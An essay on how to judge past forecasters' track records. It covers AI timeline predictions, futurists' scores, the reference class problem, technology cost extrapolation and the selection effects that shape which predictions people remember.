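The best-known collection of forecasts about AI is more useful for its pattern of dates than for a success rate. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute gathered from publications going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 were about when a machine would match human thinking, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single date.

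They reported that the predicted dates contradicted one another badly, and that the most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. They found no support for the joke that forecasters always expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. Their most quoted result was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. They had expected something like this on theoretical grounds, because they thought dating the arrival of AI was the kind of task at which experts show little skill.

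The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and reported that both authors agreed. The main clue, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, was that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant had put a false conclusion into the paper. He added that Grace could find the problem only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

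After the correction, the paper no longer supports the claim that a journalist's predicted date is as reliable as an AI researcher's. The correction doesn't show that researchers predict better, though, so the question is as open as it was before 2012.

The pattern of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years is better supported, because one can see it in the whole set of forecasts without knowing who was an expert. It suggests that forecasters couldn't tell whether AI was getting closer. If they could, their predicted dates should have stayed roughly fixed while the wait grew shorter. Someone who said "in 20 years" in 1960 was wrong by 1980. But the pattern can't show that the latest such forecasts are also wrong. Forecasts made in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away pointed to the years from 2027 to 2037, so they can't be judged yet.

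### Luu's futurists

Luu's results are far worse than Arb's. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their results. The list oddly included the musician Laurie Anderson, whom he left out along with five others, mostly because they had made few gradable predictions.

Of the eight futurists he kept, only three had made enough concrete predictions, for dates already past, to get a percentage without a heavy warning attached:

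- Patrick Dixon, a business writer, scored 10% for a book of 1998.
- Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, or 4 out of 59, on the list from Wikipedia discussed earlier. Adding borderline cases makes it 7 out of 62.
- Michio Kaku, a physicist, scored 3% for roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997).

Luu found no correct predictions from Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller or Gerard O'Neill, but each had made only a few he could check. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler wrote too vaguely for him to score.

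A forecaster can be right about a trend and wrong about what follows from it. Dixon, for example, saw that telephone lines were becoming cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Kaku said his book would be more reliable than other people's because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists, but he still expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020.

Everyone on the list did badly, so Luu added some better predictors from memory. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly for the following five to ten years, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his resolved bets, mainly by waiting until somebody says something unrealistic and betting against it. Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the 1990s that described the coming importance of the internet in detail. The memos gave no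 dates, so Luu assigns no percentage, but he rates their general picture about as highly as Yegge's predictions.

Luu concludes that the good predictors knew their subjects deeply and studied their own mistakes, while the bad ones applied one or two big ideas to everything and had what he calls a cocktail-party understanding of the details. This is plausible, and he notes that it agrees with Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting tournaments, which he read up on only when the essay was nearly finished.

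Luu's comparison is weak evidence that deep knowledge helps, however, because he remembered Yegge and the Microsoft memos for having turned out well. He admits that this may introduce biases. A proper test would also include people who had deep knowledge and were wrong. Luu mentions one, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said there was no chance of the iPhone getting significant market share, although his information was as good as the memo writers'. Luu responds that Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him. That is a fair answer for Yegge, but Yegge was forecasting his own industry a few years ahead, which is much easier than what Asimov was trying to do.

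### Why one reader sees "fine" and another sees "poor"

Karnofsky admits that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one, so he looked through the predictions and made a judgement. Asimov's seemed specific and far from obvious, and he was impressed that nearly half of them were right. He agrees that Heinlein looks bad. He also thinks the three writers were hardly trying, since they gave no probabilities and little reasoning. Forecasts of transformative AI draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, so he expects them to do better. But he thinks forecasts only as good as the three writers' would still deserve serious attention.

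Luu criticizes Karnofsky for leaving ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, because Luu thinks a near miss is a miss. Arb also marked as right some statements that Luu wouldn't have graded at all, including one that something "may well" happen and a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Arb concedes in its report that almost none of the predictions name a year, a technology and a measurable threshold. Luu therefore objects to using the predictions' success rate to support modern forecasts that specify all three.

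The complaint about near misses matters little. Counting all the unclear cases as wrong lowers Asimov's score by nine points, Clarke's by seven and Heinlein's by three, and this exaggerates the effect because some of those cases were ambiguous rather than near misses. Luu himself says the three writers would still score significantly higher than his futurists.

How strictly predictions are graded matters much more. Luu graded Yegge's nine predictions twice. He scored them 4.5 out of 9 (50%) based on what Yegge wrote, and 7 or 8 out of 9 (78% or 89%) when he gave credit for being right about the direction, as people often do for futurists.

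The score for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions also depends on how the same grades are combined. Karnofsky relied on each category's share of all the volunteers' assessments, and Luu replied that this share is meaningless when volunteers can choose which statements to grade. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a response on LessWrong, accepts most of that criticism and reworks the grades statement by statement. Of the 105 statements, 14 count as true by the most common grade, 6 by the median, and 3 if the average must round to "true". The response favors methods that keep a few outlying graders from deciding the result, which is sensible when a phrase such as "widely used" can mean different things to different people.

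The same response objects to Luu's suggestion that one could count everything short of "true" as false. A 1960 prediction for 2010 that came true in 2011 would then count the same as one for 1965 that still hasn't come true. The objection is right if the question is whether the forecaster understood where things were going, but Luu's standard is better for a reader who has to plan around the date.

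Luu's sample is also biased toward confident predictions. He discards predictions that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them false, and he criticises futurists for being too certain. Both are reasonable, but the score then leaves out a futurist's hedged statements, and the confident ones that remain are more likely to fail.

Some of the difference must come from the predictions themselves. Luu's futurists mostly predicted upheaval, often by a stated year. Clarke's correct predictions were often that progress would be less exciting than people hoped, and several of Heinlein's were that impossible things such as time travel would stay impossible. No one has had the same graders score both groups, so we don't know whether the novelists were better forecasters or only made easier claims. Luu could learn a good deal in a few days by grading a random hundred lines from Arb's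 spreadsheet.

They also disagree about how much effort improves a long-range forecast. Luu thinks today's forecasters use much the same methods as the futurists and add probabilities at the end. His example is a model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Its probability for transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing is assumed to become after 2025, an assumption Luu says has no basis. A commenter on the LessWrong response, who discloses that he is married to Cotra, replies that moving the result from 34% to 78% takes a ten-million-fold change in that assumption, and that physics and ordinary extrapolation rule out much of the range.

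Even if Cotra's model is as robust as Karnofsky says, Arb's study can't show that such work improves forecasts, since by his account it contains only casual predictions. The closest test is Kahn and Wiener's record. Their institute spent years on the subject, and about 45% of their forecasts came true, almost exactly the same share as for Asimov and Clarke. Their forecasts may have been harder to get right, and Muehlhauser has seen no sign that they trained themselves in calibration, as Karnofsky and his colleagues have. Still, their record is a reason to expect less from effort than Karnofsky does.

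Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how strictly to grade forecasts, and a forecaster who borrows a record should choose one graded as strictly as she expects readers to grade her own. If she predicts that machines will one day do most office work but gives no date, Arb's 30–45% is the closer match. If she says they will do it by 2040, she can choose between Luu's 3–10% and the 11 out of 25 that Arb found for hard, dated claims about technology. Those two figures are so far apart that she shouldn't give either much weight until she can say which of the earlier forecasters she resembles.

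## Deciding which past forecasts are similar enough to count

Suppose Ines, the forecaster who expects machines to do most office work by 2040, wants a base rate for her claim. It is an AI forecast, a technology forecast, a forecast with a deadline and an extrapolation from the falling cost of computing. It also belongs with past claims by people who thought their own time was special. Ines faces what philosophers call the reference class problem, because each of these classes has its own success rate and nothing in the claim shows which one to use.

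Many philosophers treat the reference class problem as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other accounts of probability, including those based on degrees of belief, unless they are too empty to guide anyone. He suggests treating every probability as conditional, such as the chance that the forecaster Ines is right given that this is an AI forecast, or given that it is one of hers. These probabilities can differ without contradicting each other, but Hájek concedes that she still has to decide which one to act on.

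The table gives an invented record for four of the classes.

| Class of past forecasts | Came true | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's own dated AI forecasts | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| All her technology forecasts | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Anyone's forecasts that extrapolate the cost of computing | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Anyone's forecasts that AI would do most human work by some date | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Zero successes in forty forecasts is less damning than it looks, because until such an AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed. The same was true of powered flight in 1902. A common fix adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which puts the chance that the next forecast is right at 1 in 42, or about 2%. But this treats the forty forecasts as separate trials, and if the forecasters all shared one mistaken idea, their record is closer to one failure than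 to forty.

Even without the zero, the answer ranges from 20% to 70%. In odds, that is 1:4 to 7:3, a more than ninefold difference, and Ines can move her answer that far before looking at any evidence about AI. The combined figure of 60% is also misleading by itself. Outside AI she was right 17 times out of 25, or 68%, so 60% describes neither her AI forecasts nor the rest.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised picking several classes and looking at the statistics for all of them. If they roughly agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, one has to think more. Ines can't leave that thinking to statistical tools. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that such tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once,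 but can't solve it for an individual case.

### The coffee argument

One popular argument against worrying about AI relies on a single past case. In one version, people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found this version in an online thread after seeing many others about overpopulation or global cooling. He parodies the reasoning by arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. His usual reply to such arguments is that people have also feared things that did happen.

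Alexander looks for a better argument behind it. Perhaps people mean that most technologies turn out fine, but they argue the same way about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. Perhaps they mean that the world has never ended, but those scares were about many people dying, not everyone. He adds that some prophecies of mass death came true, such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One of his readers knows someone who would answer that nobody predicted these far enough ahead to count as long-range forecasts.

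Alexander then remembered that he had once liked an argument of the same form. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about advanced AI, tells this story, and Alexander had taken it as a useful warning against being sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. He now admits the argument amounts to saying people were wrong to call one thing impossible, so they might be wrong about another. He asks how this is any better than the coffee argument.

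Either story can refute someone who claims to be absolutely certain, but few people claim that. A person who doubts he will win the lottery has no reason to change his mind when he hears that someone else won. Alexander thinks the stories may instead work by reminding people of many similar cases. The coffee story recalls the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and the Rutherford story recalls the people who said flying machines were impossible. But opposite cases are just as easy to find. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and perpetual motion really is impossible. The reminder is useful only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts anyone has shown this, or perhaps could. He also accepts that demanding such proof would rule out most ordinary argument.

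How much a single example counts as evidence depends on how the speaker found it. If he went looking for a false alarm, it shows only that there has been at least one, which everyone already knew. If he picked a case at random from all past alarms and it turned out to be false, it is weak evidence that other alarms are false too. Someone who had already counted ten false alarms and ten real dangers would go from thinking 50% of alarms are real to thinking 48% are (10 in 21).

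A sceptic can make a much better argument than the one Alexander rejects. She would collect all the prominent warnings that something new would do great harm within a few decades, made before the harm began, and count how many came true. If one in twenty had, she would give a warning about AI a starting probability of about 5%, which evidence about AI itself could still outweigh. Coffee would be just one example of a warning that failed. Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested classes that might have even lower rates, such as threats raised by people who gain from being believed, or experts' long-range predictions of catastrophe. This argument is legitimate, and Alexander's parody doesn't address it, but it is weak because nobody in the discussion had counted the warnings.

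Grading the warnings would also be difficult. Alexander notes that kings and queens feared coffee houses would foster revolution, and that coffee-house organising did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution, so even that warning may not have been a false alarm. Warnings that people act on are harder still to grade. His readers pointed out that many people remember the year-2000 computer bug and the damage to the ozone layer as experts' mistakes, although action averted most of the harm. Counting these as misses penalises warnings that worked, but if they count as hits, anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the harm. One reader had expected serious damage from the many small firms that did nothing about the computer bug, and was surprised by how little there was. That suggests the danger was partly exaggerated, though another reader proposed that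 those firms were using software the vendor had already fixed.

### Who gets to pick the class

Forecasters often call reasoning from similar cases "the outside view". The term originally meant ignoring the details of the case at hand and using the statistics of a reference class, a group of similar cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained that people now used the term for many other things, including deference to experts, intuitive corrections for bias and a distrust of anything that sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought the other methods benefited from the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting research, and he advised people to drop the phrase and say which method they meant.

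A later reviewer disagreed, arguing that people misuse many good concepts and that the outside view had often helped him form more accurate beliefs. Kokotajlo stood by his advice. It is good advice at least for judging a track record, since someone who says "on the outside view, people like Ines are usually wrong" hasn't specified which people they mean or how often those people are wrong.

Someone replied to Kokotajlo that changing the words would achieve little, because people would say "reference class" and still choose whichever class gave the answer they wanted. For example, a critic could truthfully quote 20% from Ines's record and an admirer 70%. The same person proposed a test: if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, the reasoning is only an analogy. Predicting how late this year's Christmas presents will be from how late they were in earlier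 years passes this test, but predicting a machine that can do all office work from the histories of coffee, radio and fusion power does not. Kokotajlo added a note to his post agreeing that people often call analogies reference classes when the cases are too few or too loosely similar.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that choosing a class is hopeless. The best entrants in forecasting tournaments forecast well even though each question could fit many classes. Tournament questions usually resolve within about a year, though, and involve kinds of events, such as elections and coups, that have happened many times before.

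In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant wanted to avoid choosing a reference class by recording many characteristics of past predictions and weighing them with multiple regression. Another answered that if the reference class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. Regression is a reasonable idea for a database of thousands of forecasts, but a person with thirty resolved forecasts has too few to estimate the effects of more than one or two characteristics.

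*Multitudinous outside views* raises the worry that a subjective choice of reference class makes the whole exercise "inside-views all the way down". That is partly right, because judging which forecasts are similar requires some idea of what makes forecasts succeed or fail. But that idea is much easier to criticise once the forecaster has written it down as a rule and applied it to every case.

### Four rules compared

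Counting every forecast a person has made is the easiest rule to check and the hardest to abuse, but it assumes that accuracy on one subject carries over to another, which is doubtful. Rutherford knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive, and he was still wrong about what people would be able to do with it. The dispute over Yudkowsky's record is partly about whether to count what he wrote at twenty.

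Counting only the same kind of claim avoids this problem but leaves few cases. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that one could choose between classes in the way that statisticians choose between models, an approach that a University of Kent blog describes. The main tool he discussed is Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of success rates the model has to estimate, and *L* is the probability of the actual record under the model. Lower scores are better, so splitting a class in two has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for the extra rate. If Ines treats her thirty forecasts as one class, the score is 42.4. If she separates the five about AI from the other 25, it is 40.3, so the criterion slightly favours separating them. If one more of her AI forecasts had come true, the scores would have been 41.4 and 42.1, favouring a single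 class. This procedure is consistent, which matters in court, but with a record this short, one outcome can reverse the result.

Counting forecasts made by the same method gives a larger sample, because it includes other people's forecasts. This works well if the method determines the forecast, but often it doesn't, because two people can start from the same trend line and adjust it by hand in different ways.

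The most defensible rule is to count forecasts that were open to the same source of error. Suppose all five of Ines's AI forecasts depended on firms changing how they work, and four failed because firms were slow. Machines can't take over most office work unless firms reorganise, so those misses count fully against her claim. Her forecasts about other technologies that firms had to adopt count fully too. If she made ten of those and three came true, the combined record is 4 successes in 15, or 27%. This sample is larger than her AI forecasts alone, and it excludes her correct predictions about things like battery prices, which are weak evidence about office work.

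Judgements about when AI reached the intelligence of an insect are a real example. Around 1990, Hans Moravec judged that this had happened recently. Nick Bostrom suggested in 1998 that it had happened in the 1970s, and in the 2010s other people thought it had only just happened. Some of them argued that human-level AI would follow soon, once computers had human-level processing power. The earlier judgements are a good reference class for testing this argument because each one required comparing a program with an insect, and there was no agreed way to do that.

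A forecaster can always blame an embarrassing failure on some special cause, claim to have fixed it, and leave the failure out of her record. She should therefore also leave out successes where that problem never arose, and preferably have someone else sort the cases before anyone tallies the results.

### Scoring a method on past data

Ines could also look at how well her method performs for anyone who uses it, instead of at her own record. Few people make more than a few dozen checkable forecasts in a lifetime, but a researcher can produce thousands by running an explicit method on old data. The method must be specific enough that two people with the same data would get the same forecast.

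Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the assumption that a technology's cost will continue to change at its recent percentage rate. They worked with the logarithm of the cost, *y*, which changes each year by a steady drift μ and a random shock *n*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The forecast for τ years ahead extends the average change over the last *m* years. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected squared error, measured against the technology's own year-to-year variation, is:

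(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term reflects shocks that accumulate over the forecast horizon, and the τ²/m term reflects the error in estimating the drift from only *m* years of data. When *m* is 5, the typical error at 20 years is about three times the typical error at 5 years. Raising *m* to 16 cuts the 20-year error roughly in half.

Farmer and Lafond then pretended to be at each date in the past, made forecasts from only the preceding five yearly changes, and checked them against what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a year of unusually fast or slow change tends to be followed by another. Adding one parameter for this, estimated from the same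 data, gave a good fit. Beyond 11 years there was some sign that costs fall a little more slowly than the method predicts, though few series are long enough to test this.

A forecaster can use these results to estimate how uncertain a new forecast should be. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

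However, they also had to choose a reference class, and they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because costs hadn't fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would later fail this test. The results therefore show how well the method works for technologies that turned out to improve, and someone forecasting a new technology also needs to estimate the chance that it will be one of them. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant.

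Way and colleagues used Wright's law, under which each doubling of the total amount ever produced lowers the cost by the same percentage. They report that in earlier tests, with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the errors closely matched what the theory predicted. In their own test on solar power, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. But they used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The test is therefore good evidence about what solar power will cost at a given level of production, but not about how much the world will build.

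Extrapolating by date and extrapolating by production don't provide independent evidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, and that Wright's law, which extrapolates by production, was only slightly more accurate.

### The solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, repeatedly projected solar costs that were too high. Way and colleagues found that even its most favourable scenarios, with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, were consistently too pessimistic. The models used to advise on climate policy did no better. Nine modelling teams produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection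 was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which brought it to about 20% of its starting level by the end of the decade, compared with 77% under the average projection.

All 2,905 cost forecasts were wrong in the same direction, so counting them as thousands of separate failures would be a mistake. Way and colleagues attribute much of the error to limits that the modellers had added, such as a "floor" below which the cost could never fall. Real costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Many of the models also use Wright's law, so grouping forecasts by method would put them with the forecasts that did well. The limits made the difference, and a forecaster can discover that only by looking for the source of the error.

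Forecasters may also have faced social pressure. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* quotes Gambhir, an energy researcher, who said experts risk being laughed out of the room if they forecast an 80% price fall in ten years, although solar systems had just fallen by about that much. He also warned that there could be real floors on prices, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive.

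In the agency's defence, modellers call such figures projections to show that they don't intend them as forecasts, and Way and colleagues say the agency's projections are better for established technologies such as fossil fuels. Some complaints against the agency are also unfair. A pv magazine article about forecasts that are too low mentions the agency's old claim that meeting climate goals would take 600 gigawatts of new solar power a year. The industry has since reached that level, but the claim was about what the world needed, so reaching it early doesn't make the claim a failed forecast.

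Someone reading a new solar projection from the agency in 2015 should still have expected it to be too pessimistic, since several earlier ones had been and nobody had shown that the problem was fixed. Making the same correction for every energy technology would have been wrong. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Putting all experts' forecasts of energy costs in one class would mix these opposite errors, and averaging them would make the experts look fairly accurate.

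*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from experts and from explicit methods against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The methods came closer, but both underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond's method slightly overestimated it at long range. A method's bias, like a person's, can depend on which cases one includes. One can also easily make a method look good on old data by trying many versions and reporting the one that fits best. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgartner, Way and colleagues) warns about this kind of overfitting and about selective use of data.

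Ines can use the record of cost extrapolation only to support her estimate of what computing will cost in 2040. Her claim also requires that cheap computing lead to software that can do the work, and that firms then hand the work over to it. Her own record of 4 out of 15 is still the most relevant evidence she has for that last step.

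## Correcting for which predictions are remembered

Ines's record of 4 out of 15 could be wrong if her list of forecasts is incomplete. If she forgot five cautious ones that came true, the real figure is 9 out of 20, or 45%, and scoring the fifteen more carefully would not reveal the error. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people are more likely to see, record or remember some cases than others. The problem is worse for other people's records, because most of what we know about them comes from predictions that somebody found worth repeating.

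### How predictions go missing

Many people never state their forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the failure of the field's early optimism had made them wary. He knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when human-level AI would arrive. Most researchers in those years presumably thought it was a long way off. They were right about the rest of the century, but they left few forecasts that we can now count as correct.

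Other forecasts stay inside an organisation. In the early 1950s IBM took the plans for a scientific computer, the 701, to about 20 firms, expecting orders for five machines, and got orders for 18. Outsiders know about the forecast because Thomas Watson Jr., the company's president, told stockholders about it in 1953. It made a good story because the result beat the forecast. IBM would have had less reason to bring it up if the company had expected 18 orders and got five.

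Even a published forecast can be left out of the record when nobody quotes it. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote a widely read paper about partnership between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Muehlhauser contrasts this caution with the bolder forecasts that people usually quote from the period.

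### Predictions that nobody made

The best-known failed prediction about computers is probably fake. Thomas Watson of IBM is usually said to have predicted in 1943 a world market for perhaps five computers. The Centre for Computing History's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers* attributes the remark to him, but the IEEE Computer Society marks it "probably apocryphal". Accounts differ on whether the speaker was Watson or his son. The journalist Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about the elder Watson, doubts that he said it. Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that Maney looked into about six famous remarks by technology leaders and found only one genuine.

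In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro gives IBM's explanation that somebody misunderstood the 1953 remarks about the 701. The earliest source that Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, had found for the quotation was a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. IBM's explanation is plausible but may not be complete, because the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had already printed a similar story about Watson in 1965.

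Even without the Watson quotation, there is evidence that experts underestimated the demand for computers. Around 1951 the mathematician Douglas Hartree reportedly said that three machines would handle all the calculations Britain would ever need. His remark is a better example of this mistake than the Watson line, which would be a poor one even if it were real, because it is about the market in 1943, when five computers may well have been enough.

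Early AI researchers have a similar problem. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Its author misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the Moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

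Minsky later said that his view at the time had been "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981, so hindsight bias may have led him to remember his view as more accurate than it was. Even without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's record on dates is poor, because he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

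Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because in the same passage Simon said that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But the context doesn't weaken the technical claim much, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines do every job better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there. Simon's forecast about machines' abilities was about as bold as it sounds, and it failed. The usual quotation mainly leaves out his view that people would still have work.

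### Why a famous success can be a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They tested this on the forecasts that about 50 economists gave the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2002 and July 2005. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). They then compared each economist's success with extreme forecasts to his or her overall accuracy.

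Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that economists who did better on extreme events did worse in general. One analyst got six extreme forecasts right, more than anyone else, but that analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. The most accurate economists stayed closest to conventional wisdom. In two laboratory experiments by Denrell and Fang, people whose wild bets paid off were, on average, the worst predictors.

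Their explanation is that extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. People who overreact to a single sign will predict them often and sometimes be right. Denrell's example is Sung Won Sohn, who visited a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people had a lot of money to spend. He predicted high inflation when most economists expected it to be low, and his forecast was the most accurate. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

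Suppose, for example, that 900 cautious forecasters predict an extreme event 1% of the time and 100 bold ones predict it 30% of the time, and that nobody in either group can tell when one is coming. If the event happens, 9 cautious forecasters and 30 bold ones will have predicted it. So 30 of the 39 successful forecasters, or 77%, are bold, although only 10% of all the forecasters are. If such events happen in one year out of twenty, the bold forecasters are wrong about 32% of the time and the cautious ones about 6%.

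This example assumes that nobody has real foresight. Suppose there are also ten experts who predict 90% of extreme events and hardly ever raise a false alarm. After one event, they make up 9 of the 48 people who predicted it. After two events, about 17 people will have predicted both: 8 experts and 9 bold forecasters who got lucky. Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke, which is only just true here. You can tell the two groups apart by their predictions in years without an extreme event. Over twenty such years, a bold forecaster would raise about six false alarms and an expert hardly any.

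Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that people who judge forecasts only after extreme events can prefer a deliberately bad forecaster to an ideal one. In their simulation, the ideal forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds a large fixed amount to each of the ideal forecaster's forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. But in the cases where the outcome was in the top 5%, the extremist has the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. The distortion goes away if cases are grouped by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. To judge someone known for predicting a crash, a reader should therefore look up every time that person predicted one.

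According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who correctly predict a disruptive technology. The warning probably applies to anyone whose reputation rests on one success. But the economists' data cover only three years of repeated forecasts of a few quantities, and don't show that conventional wisdom is the best guide to technologies nobody has built yet. Even in economics, the consensus tends to miss ordinary recessions, as FT Alphaville points out.

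The reasons behind a successful prediction also matter. FT Alphaville praises a 2006 speech in which the economist Nouriel Roubini explained how a housing collapse could spread through the financial system. Readers could check his argument before the crash, and it would have been useful even if the recession had been mild, whereas they had much less to check in Sohn's observation about jeans.

### When failures are what people remember

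People also remember some failed predictions better than successful ones. Denrell mentions people who thought Elvis and the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. Their predictions were probably sensible given the evidence at the time, but people went back and found them once the musicians were famous. Nobody looks for the equally confident dismissals of bands that then disappeared.

Some collections of predictions contain little except failures. They include the 1981 book in which Shapiro found the Watson quotation and Pessimists Archive, which Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes as a project to remind people of the hysteria and moral panic that often greet new technologies. These collections are useful for finding old predictions but not for calculating a success rate, because they rarely include accurate warnings, which no longer sound surprising. For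 example, many people warned between the world wars that aircraft would bomb cities, but that warning now reads as common knowledge.

Knowing that each example is true does little to stop a selective set of examples from misleading people. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* found in experiments that true but selectively chosen information can strongly change people's beliefs. The paper is about stories of successful people and firms, but there is no obvious reason why stories of failed predictions would be less misleading.

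These two distortions usually don't cancel out, because they affect different judgements. Famous successes make individual forecasters look better than they are, while famous failures make whole kinds of forecast, such as warnings about technology, look worse.

### Two essays on past warnings

*The doomers were right* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer algon33, claims that the alarmists were correct in some standard examples of foolish alarm. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. The essay makes the same claim about warnings over changes in sexual morality and marriage, which someone with the old values would think events had confirmed.

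The essay makes a good point that people tend to call a warning a panic when they don't mind what happened, even if the warning predicted it. But its evidence is uneven. The case of the textile workers is well documented, but it would be hard to establish that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The examples also come from a list of supposed false alarms, so they show that some were accurate but not how many. None of them is close in scale to a warning that a technology will kill everyone.

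Ben Landau-Taylor reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He finds no popular belief before the First World War that technology was about to destroy civilisation. Victorian intellectuals worried about running out of coal, but the public paid almost no attention. Such fears have followed one another since 1918, including air war, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. In his account, serious thinkers describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years most people lose interest. He thinks fear of AI is following the same path.

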